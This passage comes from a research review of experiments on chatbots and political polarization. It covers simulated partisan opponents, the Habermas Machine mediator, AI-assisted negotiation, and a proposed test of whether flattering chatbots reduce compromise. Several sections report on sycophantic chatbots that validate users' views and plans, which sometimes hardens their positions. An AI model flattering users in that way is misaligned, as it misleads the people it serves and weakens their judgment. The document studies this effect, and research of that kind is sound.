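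That figure may be too high. The researchers excluded people for reasons such as switching browser tabs more than twice, which left 198 people in the first group, 244 in the second and 237 in the third. If the groups started out equal in size, the first lost many more people than the others, perhaps including those who least wanted to hear from a Republican.

A later experiment with 1,104 Democrats is more reliable because it also measured warmth before the chat. A five-minute chat with a simulated Republican raised warmth by 9.8 points more than a five-minute chat about cats and dogs (d = 0.46). A week later, the difference was 1.0 point (interval −0.4 to 2.5). A second analysis, based on people's rank order, suggested that about a fifth of the effect remained.

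The chats also made people slightly more willing to talk to a real opponent. In one experiment, 1,069 people from both parties had a five-minute chat, then chose between talking with a real member of the other party for three minutes and reflecting on death for three minutes. They had to do whichever they picked. Of those who had discussed immigration with a simulated opponent, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of those who had discussed pets. The alternative was deliberately unpleasant, and far fewer people might start such a conversation if they could do something else.

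People's own opinions on the environment or immigration were not a main outcome in any of these experiments. Participants were told to learn what the other side thinks, and it is easier to keep one's own opinion while doing that than while arguing about who is right.

Lira Luttges and colleagues think the chatbots worked mainly by providing information. A language model rated the simulated opponents much higher than the chatbots that talked about pets for contradicting stereotypes, but not consistently higher for friendliness. This is weak evidence, since a conversation about cats has no partisan stereotypes to contradict. In a separate study of 500 people, those whose beliefs about the other party became more accurate also tended to warm to it more, which is more informative but only a correlation.

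### Allies who disagree and opponents who agree

A real political opponent usually belongs to the other party and also disagrees with you. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* studied these two differences separately. In September 2025, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each picked an issue, wrote down their view and discussed it with a chatbot for up to four exchanges. The researchers randomly varied the chatbot's stated party and whether it agreed with the participant. A Democrat who opposed a tariff policy might therefore talk to a chatbot presented as a Republican who also opposed it, or as a fellow Democrat who supported it.

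The comparison condition was an ally who agreed, because people most often talk politics with someone like that. No group went without a chat.

| Outcome, compared with an agreeing ally | Disagreeing ally | Agreeing opponent | Disagreeing opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in warmth between own party and the other (0 to 100) | −3.1 | −5.3 | −3.0 |
| Extremity of own opinion on the issue | no significant difference | no significant difference | no significant difference |
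| Satisfaction with the conversation (five-point scale) | −0.80 | −0.28 | −0.71 |
| Willingness to discuss politics again with the party the chatbot represented (five-point scale) | −0.23 | −0.63 | −0.82 |

The agreeing opponent narrowed the gap mainly by making people 4.3 points warmer towards the other party. The disagreeing ally did so mainly by making people 2.3 points cooler towards their own party, which is less clearly an improvement. The disagreeing opponent's effect disappeared among participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. The researchers suspect that this effect came partly from the chatbot's instructions to stay civil.

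When asked about their willingness to talk politics again, people who met an ally answered about their own party, and people who met an opponent answered about the other one. Most people probably prefer to discuss politics with their own side anyway, so the low scores in the last two columns do not show that the conversations put them off. A fairer comparison is among people who met an ally, where disagreement left them somewhat less willing to talk politics with their own party.

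When 1,627 participants answered the questions again at least four weeks later, the differences in warmth were no longer significant. The only lasting effect was that people who had met a disagreeing ally still saw their party's views as further from their own.

### Arguing for or against one's own view

Both of those studies used conversations designed to be friendly. *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people should argue instead, and for which side. Of its 527 American participants, 469 argued with a chatbot running GPT-5.1, typically for about 16 minutes, and 58 wrote an essay alone.

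Some participants defended their own view while the chatbot argued against it. Others played devil's advocate, so the chatbot defended the view they really held. The conversation was also either a debate, in which the chatbot kept arguing to win, or a discussion, in which it looked for common ground.

Based on research on classroom debates, the team expected playing devil's advocate to have a larger effect than defending one's own view. Instead, people who defended their own view ended up with a smaller gap between their opinions of the two sides' supporters (d = 0.21) and moved further towards the other side on the issue (d = 0.20) than those who played devil's advocate. Defending their own view to the chatbot also shifted people's positions more than writing an essay for their own side (d = 0.43), but the corresponding effect on feelings narrowly missed significance (d = 0.33, p = 0.058).

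This is probably because people responded more to the chatbot's arguments than to their own. Someone who defends mail-in voting hears a fluent case against it, while a devil's advocate who favours mail-in voting but argues against it hears a fluent case for what she already believes, much as she would from a chatbot that validates her views. Also, 17% of the devil's advocates did not argue their assigned side.

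When people defended their own view, debate and discussion had similar effects on hostility. A chatbot that argued hard against someone's real opinion therefore did not make that person more hostile, at least when the person had agreed to a paid exercise. When people played devil's advocate, discussion reduced hostility more than debate did (d = 0.26).

Two weeks later, 350 participants returned for a second session on a different issue, and the improvement in feelings had disappeared. The second survey asked about supporters and opponents of the new issue, so it could not show whether people still felt better about those on the other side of the first one. Devil's advocates scored slightly higher than before on a general measure of perspective-taking (d of about 0.16), but this result was exploratory. The researchers did not measure willingness to talk again.

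Changes in factual beliefs may last longer. Costello and colleagues (2024) found that a short conversation with a language model could durably reduce belief in conspiracy theories. According to Lira Luttges and colleagues, such conversations have also shifted voters' preferences between candidates in real elections and persuaded people more effectively than human debaters did.

### Whether simulated opponents resemble real ones

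A polite chatbot could reduce hostility by giving a false picture of the other side. Lira Luttges and colleagues tested part of this possibility in their study of 500 people by asking real partisans and the chatbots the same six questions about buying environmentally friendly products. On a scale from 1 to 5, real Republicans averaged 3.7 and the simulated Republican 3.1. Real Democrats averaged 4.1 and the simulated Democrat 4.6. Both chatbots were more extreme than the people they represented, so on this issue they made the parties look further apart than they are, rather than closer.

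Democrats still learned from the simulated Republican because their own guesses had been even less accurate than the chatbot. They had placed the average Republican on the anti-environmental side of the scale. Republicans had much less to correct, since their average guess about Democrats was closer to the truth than the chatbot was, but their accuracy also improved a little. Many individual guesses can be wrong even when their average is close to the truth, so individual Republicans could still improve. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions twice.

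The chatbot posing as an agreeing opponent is more likely to mislead. It adopted each participant's view, and participants who talked to it then rated the other party's position as 11 points closer to their own on a 100-point scale. It agreed because of its instructions, not because of polling data. If hardly any Republicans share a Democrat's view on guns, she comes away with a false belief about what Republicans think. Participants seem to have suspected this, since they rated the chatbots that broke expectations as less representative of real partisans.

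It is harder to check whether a chatbot has the manners of a real opponent than whether it has the opinions of one. A real opponent can interrupt, take offence or refuse to explain. Someone used to a patient chatbot might find this worse than expected and give up on such conversations. But people tend to overestimate how unpleasant it will be to hear from the other side, so a polite chatbot might correct an exaggerated fear. The experiment in which 67% chose a real conversation measured that choice, not how the conversation went.

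In an earlier experiment by Santoro and Broockman, which Lira Luttges and colleagues cite, strangers from opposite parties became less hostile after describing their perfect day to each other, but not after debating their disagreements. People may enjoy arguing about politics with a chatbot because nobody is there to judge them. If so, the goodwill may not last when they argue with a neighbour.

### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

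A chatbot can also act as a mediator. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built on Chinchilla, a language model now several generations old. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

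A round lasted about 15 minutes and went as follows:

1. Each member of a group, usually five people, privately wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model wrote a batch of candidate group statements. A second model used each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank them.
3. The software treated these predictions as votes and held a simulated election.
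4. The group members ranked several winners of such elections themselves, and the software returned the overall winner to them.
5. Each person privately wrote a critique of that statement. The system used the critiques to draft revised statements, which the group ranked again.
6. Everyone chose between the original winner and the revised one.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) reports that each simulated election had 16 candidates and that people ranked four winners. The participants never spoke to one another. Tessler and colleagues compare the system to a mediator who meets each party privately before making a proposal.

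The elections favour statements that few people put last. In an invented example, two members want to lower the voting age, two want to keep it at 18, and one wants to try a lower age in local elections first. The first four all rank the local trial second. It therefore beats each of the other two options by three votes to two and wins, although only one person ranks it first. The voting rule, called the Schulze method, always picks an option that beats every other option head-to-head, if there is one.

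### What groups preferred and how far they moved

Tessler and colleagues compared the Habermas Machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six, randomly choosing one member of each group to write statements for the other five. These mediators received training and could earn a generous bonus. Group members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. The mediators were not professionals, so the result does not show that the machine would outperform an experienced mediator.

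People preferred the statement revised using the critiques to the original 64 to 68% of the time, depending on the sample. To test whether they preferred it only because it came later, the researchers ran another experiment in which some of the new statements ignored the critiques. People ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

Tessler and colleagues measured opinions separately from support for the statements:

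group agreement = difference between % who agree and % who disagree with a position

Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five split three to two, one person joining the majority raises agreement by 40 points, from 20 to 60. The average rise is therefore about the same as one person switching in every fifth such group. In the first sample, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

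Agreement did not rise in 75 other groups whose members read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator. The researchers recruited these groups separately, so the comparison was not fully randomized. The members also did not talk to each other, so the study did not test whether the AI mediator works better than conversation. In an exploratory analysis, groups converged about as much when they had preferred the human mediator's statement as when they had preferred the AI's, so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

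Opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, but the revised statements gave minorities more weight than their share of the group. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average but had a weight of 36% in the revised text, probably because they had more to criticize in the first version.

The team also ran three weekly online sessions with 200 people who resembled the UK population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. In all these studies, people rated their positions immediately before and after a session, so the results don't show how long the changes lasted.

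### Later tests, uses and criticisms

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment with people. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) re-ran the method without participants, using a small Google model. Producing up to 50 candidate statements instead of one did not clearly improve scores on the paper's automatic measures. This seems to conflict with the original team's finding that the simulated election contributed most to people's support for the statements. However, the original system had learned to predict preferences from real participants' rankings, and an automatic score is a poor substitute for asking people.

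Other researchers have used chatbots to prepare people for a discussion with each other, rather than to simulate an opponent. Revel (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, randomly assigned 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups to reflect on the topic with a chatbot, reflect alone or not reflect at all. The chatbot helped people structure their thinking without steering them towards a view. Groups that used it had better discussions afterwards, judged by features such as justified arguments and respect for counterarguments (d = 0.31 compared with no reflection and 0.27 compared with reflecting alone). The improvement was largest in groups that disagreed. Participants also reported more empathy with those who disagreed with them.

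Public bodies have used related tools more than the Habermas Machine itself. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Polis, which maps clusters of agreement in large groups, and vTaiwan, a Taiwanese initiative that uses Polis to inform government action. The Washington, D.C., city government used a Stanford platform at a public session on the city's use of AI, according to The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC*. *Habermolt* (2026) delegates deliberation to AI representatives because people have limited time to read, write and return to a discussion. That saves effort, but people who never read the other side's arguments don't get the chance to reconsider their own views.

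Several critics question what the Habermas Machine's ratings mean. In a letter to *Science*, summarized in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argued that people may trust the system because they think it is more objective than it is. Participants knew that an algorithm had written the group statements, but designers chose how to train the models and count the votes, and different choices could have produced different statements.

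A more basic objection is that the system has the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas himself did not make consensus the goal of deliberation. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) objects that the tool gives humans a secondary role. The system's developers, Tessler, Evans and colleagues, concede part of this in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026). They acknowledge that people who never meet have little chance to build trust or empathy, and that without these, a policy everyone supports on paper may fail.

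They also warn that in much larger groups, seeking approval could produce short, bland statements. Minority views might also be represented less well. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had ordinary language models summarize 300 opinions at a time and found that the summaries consistently represented unusual opinions less well than others. The Habermas Machine did not have this problem in groups of five, but nobody has shown that it would avoid the problem in groups of hundreds.

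### Endorsing a statement and giving something up

A person can endorse a shared statement without conceding anything. In the cycle lane example above, Ruth and Owen could both sign a statement that the street should be safe for cyclists and good for its shops, and still disagree about the parking spaces.

Compromise, as *Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View* (2026) puts it, "requires concessions from the parties involved". Briman and Shapiro (2025), in *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, use a model that makes this measurable. Each person has an ideal outcome and can support a proposal that is closer to it than the status quo is:

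distance from proposal to ideal < distance from status quo to ideal

Suppose Ruth wants to remove 20% of the parking, Owen wants to remove 80%, and the town has so far removed none. Both would prefer removing 35% to removing none, though neither would get their ideal. Removing 35% is 15 points from Ruth's ideal, while removing none is 20 points away. For Owen, the distances are 45 and 80 points. Ruth would reject a plan to remove 50%, halfway between their ideals, because it is 30 points from hers.

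The Habermas Machine experiments measured whether people liked a statement and where they stood on the issue, but not what they would accept in a binding decision. Participants' answers suggest that many gave up little. In 60% of cases, people reported that their view had not changed, and in 67% they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original paragraph did, so both were true in at least 27% of cases. Those people had found a better wording for what they already thought, or a statement broad enough to include it.

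Tessler and colleagues suggest that people may endorse a statement as a fair account of a "settled disagreement" without fully agreeing with it. Such a statement can still be useful, because a group that agrees on where its members differ has a clearer starting point for bargaining.

Dividing a sum of money comes closer to a real concession, since a dollar given to one cause can't go to another. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three allocated money to charities, with or without an AI facilitator in the conversation. Average satisfaction was 4.5 both without a facilitator and with either of two versions. People also felt about equally heard, at 4.5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either version.

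## How the experiments compare and how to test compromise

Dividing money among charities required people to give something up, unlike the tasks in most of the other experiments. The table lists the main experiments, starting with those on feeds and search. "No clear change" means the researchers detected no effect, though they may have missed a small one.

| Study | What people got | Compared with | Length | Outcome | Direction of effect |
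|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and colleagues | The other side's tweets | No offer of the tweets | 1 month | Policy opinions | Republicans more conservative, Democrats no clear change |
| Levy | Offer of opposing news outlets on Facebook | Offer of like-minded outlets | About 2 months | Affective polarization | Slightly lower |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Fewer like-minded posts on Facebook | Ordinary feed | 3 months | Eight attitude measures | No clear change |
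| Guess and colleagues | Newest-first feed on Facebook and Instagram | Ranked feed | 3 months | Opinions and affective polarization | No clear change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Switch to the ranked feed on X | Staying on the chronological feed | 7 weeks | Opinions on current issues | More conservative |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts on X | Unaltered feed | 1 week | Warmth towards the other party | Warmer |
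| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings | Usual rankings | Up to 6 months | Affective polarization | Slightly lower |
| Leung and Urminsky | Search for caffeine's benefits | Search for its risks | One search | Belief that caffeine is healthy | Stronger |
| Sharma and colleagues | Search chatbot that agreed | Neutral search chatbot | One session | Slant of people's queries | More one-sided |
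| Batista and Griffiths | Examples that fitted a guess | Examples that broke it | About 5 minutes | Confidence in the guess | Higher |
| Rathje and colleagues | Validating chatbot | Chat about pets | One conversation | Attitude extremity and certainty | Higher |
| Naveed and Fain | Strongly sycophantic chatbot | Same model without instructions | Three discussions | How often opinions changed | No clear change |
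| Cheng and colleagues | Approving chatbot | Disapproving chatbot | Eight turns | Repair intention | Lower |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic chatbot | Neutral chatbot | One conversation | Blame and perspective-taking | No clear change |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic chatbot | Neutral chatbot | 3 weeks | Satisfaction with social interactions | Slightly lower |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary chatbot | No chat | About 3 minutes | Gap between choices of people who leaned opposite ways | Narrower |
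| Conlon and Schwardmann | More sycophantic chatbot | No chat | About 3 minutes | The same gap | No clear change |
| Shi and colleagues | Personal conversations with ChatGPT | Non-personal conversations | 28 days | Preference for discussing personal issues with a human | Lower |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks without AI | One day without AI | 2 weeks | Frequency of in-person contact | Higher |
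| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Chatbot playing an opponent | Chat about pets | 5 minutes | Warmth towards the other party | Warmer, but mostly faded within a week |
| Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues | Defending one's own view to a chatbot | Playing devil's advocate | About 16 minutes | Gap in feelings about the two sides' supporters | Smaller |
| Tessler and colleagues | Group statements drafted by AI | Groups without a mediator | About 15 minutes | Agreement within the group | Higher |

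Among the chatbot experiments in the table, no two teams both used the same comparison condition and measured the same outcome, so results that seem to conflict may all be right. Most of these experiments lasted minutes, and the ones that ran for weeks mainly measured people's social lives, so there is little evidence about how months of talking to an agreeable chatbot affect people's opinions.

### One chatbot, three estimates

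In the live chats about real quarrels, repair intention averaged about 4.4 with the approving chatbot and 4.9 with the disapproving one, a difference of about 0.5 points. If the study had also included a neutral chat group that averaged 4.5 and a no-chat group that averaged 4.7, the approving chatbot would have lowered repair intention by about 0.1 points compared with the neutral chat and 0.3 points compared with no chat.

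Each figure would be useful for a different purpose. A company considering a more critical chatbot would use the 0.5, and someone choosing between consulting the chatbot and deciding alone would use the 0.3. The 0.1 is the effect of affirmation itself, in a conversation that would have taken place anyway.

The extra groups are invented, but the effects measured in real experiments also depend on the comparison group. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the gap between people who leaned opposite ways was about the same with the more sycophantic chatbot as with no chat, but 0.19 standard deviations wider than with the ordinary chatbot. Rathje and colleagues' validating chatbot made opinions about 2.7 points more extreme than a chat about pets did, and about 5 points more extreme than a challenging chatbot did.

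Leaving out a group without AI can also make a tool look better than it is. In *AI-Mediated Negotiation* (2026), 267 people used a negotiation coach called Trucey, a generic chatbot or a plain handbook. Trucey reduced people's fear more than the generic chatbot (d = 0.27). But people felt more empowered with the handbook than with either chatbot (d = 0.40), and they found the handbook easier to use.

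A group with no chat is an imperfect comparison too, because a chat also gives people time to think. Without a chatbot, many people with a quarrel would have talked to a friend, but none of the experiments in the table had a group that did.

### Whether users want agreement

The choice of comparison also explains much of the disagreement between studies about what users want. People preferred sycophantic chatbots to neutral or critical ones, but not to an ordinary chatbot that already agreed with them often.

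The way researchers asked may matter too. Participants can give a high rating without consequence, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann gave people an incentive to answer honestly about reusing the chatbot. Offering people in a real quarrel an incentivized choice between an ordinary chatbot and a critical one would help separate these explanations.

What people say they value is a poor guide here. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which truthfulness was the quality people most often said they wanted from AI. How much people approve of a chatbot may not reflect how useful it is, either. In a second study by the same team, 198 people each revised emails with feedback from one of the four chatbot versions used in the policy discussions, and the quality of the final drafts did not differ significantly between versions.

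### Stand-ins for compromise

Most outcomes in the table are stand-ins for compromise. Researchers measure warmth or extremity because they reasonably expect people who like their opponents, or hold milder views, to compromise more. But these measures do not reliably change together. The ranked feed on X changed opinions without changing feelings about the parties, and opposing news on Facebook slightly reduced hostility without changing opinions. Willingness to compromise could also change independently of both feelings and opinions.

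A few outcomes come closer to measuring compromise. Participants in the written disputes could apologize in their letters, but only to fictional people. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants played games in which cooperation cost money, but each person decided alone and nobody could make a counteroffer.

### Experiments in which people bargained

In some recent experiments, people bargained with help from AI, but these experiments did not test the effect of flattery. None of the feed experiments in the table had participants negotiate.

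In January 2026, Yang and Nyarko had 344 people negotiate in pairs over the sale of a web address, for a bonus of up to $3 each (*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, 2026). Some pairs kept the deal they reached. For the others, a chatbot then interviewed each person privately and proposed a revised deal, which took effect only if both accepted. Both accepted in 65 of 75 pairs (87%).

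A buyer who urgently needs the address will hide her deadline while they are negotiating the price, because the seller could use it to demand more. Once they have agreed on the price, she can reveal the deadline, and the seller may turn out to want a quick sale too.

But hardly anyone had to concede anything, because the proposals kept the original price in 73 of the 75 pairs and added terms such as payment dates and help with the transfer. People who got a proposal were more satisfied with their final deal than those who didn't (5.64 versus 4.90 out of 7). Some of this difference may come from the attention people got in an interview or from hearing that the proposal was good for both sides, since the other pairs had no comparable conversation. The researchers also did not score what the deals were worth.

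Hale and Gratch (2026) studied a more heated dispute in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*. A buyer believes he received the wrong basketball jersey, the seller refuses a refund, and each has posted a bad review of the other. In the experiment, 164 people played the seller, and a chatbot always played the buyer. Disputes ended in a walkout 47% of the time with an AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with an untrained human mediator. These differences were not statistically significant, but with groups of about 55, the study could reliably detect only gaps of roughly 27 percentage points or more.

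The AI mediator calmed the sellers, whose messages contained less negative emotion after it intervened. It also suggested trade-offs at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. Calmer sellers did not clearly reach more agreements, which is another reason to measure agreement directly.

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) measured joint gains directly. In the experiment, 243 people in groups of three traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. They could use an AI adviser that suggested trades, a coach that commented on their own proposals, or a delegate that traded for them. Total gains rose significantly only with the delegate, because people often altered or ignored the other tools' suggestions. Yet 44% preferred the adviser and 19% the delegate. The delegate's proposals also raised non-users' gains by 21.6%, so one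 person's private use of AI can change the outcome for the whole group. However, the players had no opinions or grievances to defend.

The study most directly relevant to flattery, *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026), ended before any bargaining began. Students prepared for a fictional dispute with roommates about chores, guests and quiet hours, 20 with a chatbot and 18 with a professional mediator. The chatbot affirmed the student in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% for the mediators. Afterwards, students who had used the chatbot rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before (+0.20 on a five-point scale), while those who had worked with a mediator rated them as less important (−0.36).

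That is what we would expect if affirmation makes people hold their positions more firmly, but the groups were very small, and the chatbot differed from the mediators in many other ways. Revised instructions cut the affirmation rate to 16.8% among 22 more students. Bergen and Kraus did not randomly assign students to the old and new versions, so they cannot tell what effect the reduction had.

### A direct test

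An experiment could test whether a flattering chatbot makes its user concede less to a real opponent. Researchers would recruit people with strong views on a public issue and pair each with someone who holds the opposite view. Each pair would get $60 to divide between two campaign groups, one on each side of the issue, and $20 to divide between themselves. They would have 15 minutes to agree on both splits by text. If they failed, neither they nor the campaign groups would get any money.

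The stakes are realistic. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), 216 people bargained over chips without AI for about half an hour and earned an average of $12.24.

Before the negotiation, both people would privately write down their ideal division and how much of their own cash they would trade for a larger donation to their side. One of them, chosen at random, would then prepare for ten minutes in one of four ways:

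- with a sycophantic chatbot, which supports the person's views and plans
- with a neutral chatbot, which sets out several perspectives without taking sides
- with a critical chatbot, which questions the person's views and plans
- with no chatbot, by writing private notes

The partner would always write notes, which would give everyone the same time to think. This design would produce all three estimates for the same sycophantic chatbot.

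Agreement within 15 minutes is the simplest outcome. The second is how far the person who prepared in one of the four ways gives ground:

distance conceded = dollars for own campaign in the ideal division − dollars for own campaign in the last division offered or accepted

If Ruth, the baker who opposes the cycle lane, wants $50 for a shopkeepers' campaign before the chat and her last offer is $20, she has conceded $30. The measure uses her last offer so that pairs who fail to agree still count, and her ideal from before the chat because a chatbot might persuade her to aim higher.

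Only one person chats because of this measure. When Ruth and Owen divide a fixed sum, every dollar Ruth gives up goes to Owen. If both had used the same chatbot and reached a deal, their combined concessions would depend only on where they started, so they wouldn't show the chatbot's effect. A later experiment could give both people a chatbot to see whether agreements become rarer.

The third outcome is joint payoff, which adds up what the deal is worth to each person:

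joint payoff = sum over both people of (cash + value of a donated dollar × dollars for own campaign)

Suppose Ruth would give up 20 cents to send another dollar to the shopkeepers, and Owen would give up 60 cents to send one to the cyclists. For simplicity, neither cares how much the other's campaign gets. If they split the donation and the cash equally, the deal is worth $16 to Ruth and $28 to Owen, or $44 in total. If the cyclists get the whole $60 donation and Ruth takes $18 of the cash, the deal is worth $18 to her and $38 to Owen, or $56 in total. Ruth is $2 better off than under the equal split, even though she conceded the entire donation. A large concession can therefore be a good trade, and researchers would misread it if they didn't look at the joint payoff.

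Hale and Gratch used a similar score, based on how sellers divided 100 points among the disputed issues. The sellers' priorities before and after the dispute were only moderately correlated (0.58). Researchers should therefore ask people for their priorities at both times and check whether the result depends on which set they use.

Simulated pairs would be a cheap way to rehearse this experiment, but a poor substitute for running it with people. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) compares how far people and language models moved from their own solo choices towards their partner's when the pair had to decide together. Among people, the bolder partner moved further than the cautious one (0.54 against 0.34), but in one simulated population the cautious partner moved further (0.67 against 0.36). Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues also warn in *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible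 Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) that there is little evidence of how well such simulations match real behaviour.

After four weeks, the pairs would return and divide a new sum over a different issue, without any preparation. They could choose the same partner or someone new, which would show whether the first negotiation had made them reluctant to work together again. Because these pairs are strangers with no friendship to protect, a companion study could recruit housemates with a real dispute about chores or bills. Researchers would later check whether the housemates had kept to their agreement.

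### How many pairs it would take

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists (the study's power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it does not. For two groups of equal size, the standard formula is:

units per condition = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. Because d is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many units. In this experiment the unit is the pair, which doubles the number of people:

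| Effect to detect (d) | Pairs per condition | People per condition | People in all four conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 392 | 784 | 3,136 |
| 0.1 | 1,568 | 3,136 | 12,544 |

An effect of 0.2 may be optimistic. Ibrahim and colleagues found effects of about that size on feelings and expectations when they compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, but effects on what people give up could be smaller. A sample of 392 pairs per condition would be enough to detect a fall in the agreement rate from 60% to 50%. If every pair agreed, the smaller version would pay out about $125,000 in donations and cash, and the larger one four times as much.

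Adjusting for answers people give before the chat, such as their ideal divisions, can reduce the number of pairs needed. If those answers explain a quarter of the variation in concessions, the number falls from 392 to 294.

Treating the two members of a pair as independent would overstate how much information their responses provide. They took part in the same conversation, so if it went badly, both will probably be dissatisfied. If their satisfaction ratings have a correlation of 0.5, 784 people in pairs provide only as much information about the average as 523 unrelated people. Yang and Nyarko checked that their results held when they accounted for this dependence.

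### Dropout, guessing and changing models

When one person drops out, the experiment loses the whole pair. If 10% of people drop out independently, 19% of pairs lose at least one member, and researchers would need to start with 484 pairs per condition to finish with 392. They should assign conditions only after both people have arrived. If either person leaves after that, the pair should count as having failed to agree, since the chatbot may be the reason that person left.

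Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find. Someone whose chatbot has just criticized her might concede to look reasonable. Having participants negotiate over real money helps, because conceding to please the researchers would lose money for her own side. Researchers could also describe the study in the invitation as research on preparing for negotiations, then ask participants at the end what they thought it was about. They could then check whether the effect appears among those who guessed wrong.

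Testing three outcomes raises the probability of at least one false alarm from 5% to 14%, if none has a real effect and they are independent. Comparing the sycophantic chatbot with three alternatives raises it further. The researchers should therefore name one main test in advance, such as whether people concede a different amount after a sycophantic chat than after a neutral one, and apply a stricter threshold to the rest. Yang and Nyarko did much the same, with one main outcome and a correction across four others. If all three outcomes had to count equally, dividing the 5% threshold by three would raise the number of pairs needed to detect an effect of d = 0.2 from 392 to about 524.

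Companies may update or withdraw a chatbot during a long study. If researchers tested the sycophantic version in spring and the neutral one in autumn, they could mistake the effect of an update for an effect of flattery. Running all four conditions at the same time prevents this, and a downloadable model stays the same as long as the researchers keep a copy. The result would still describe one model at one time. To show how it applies to later models, the researchers could publish the chatbot's instructions and measure how often it sided with its user, then send the same opening messages to each new model, as Conlon and Schwardmann did with 102 other models.
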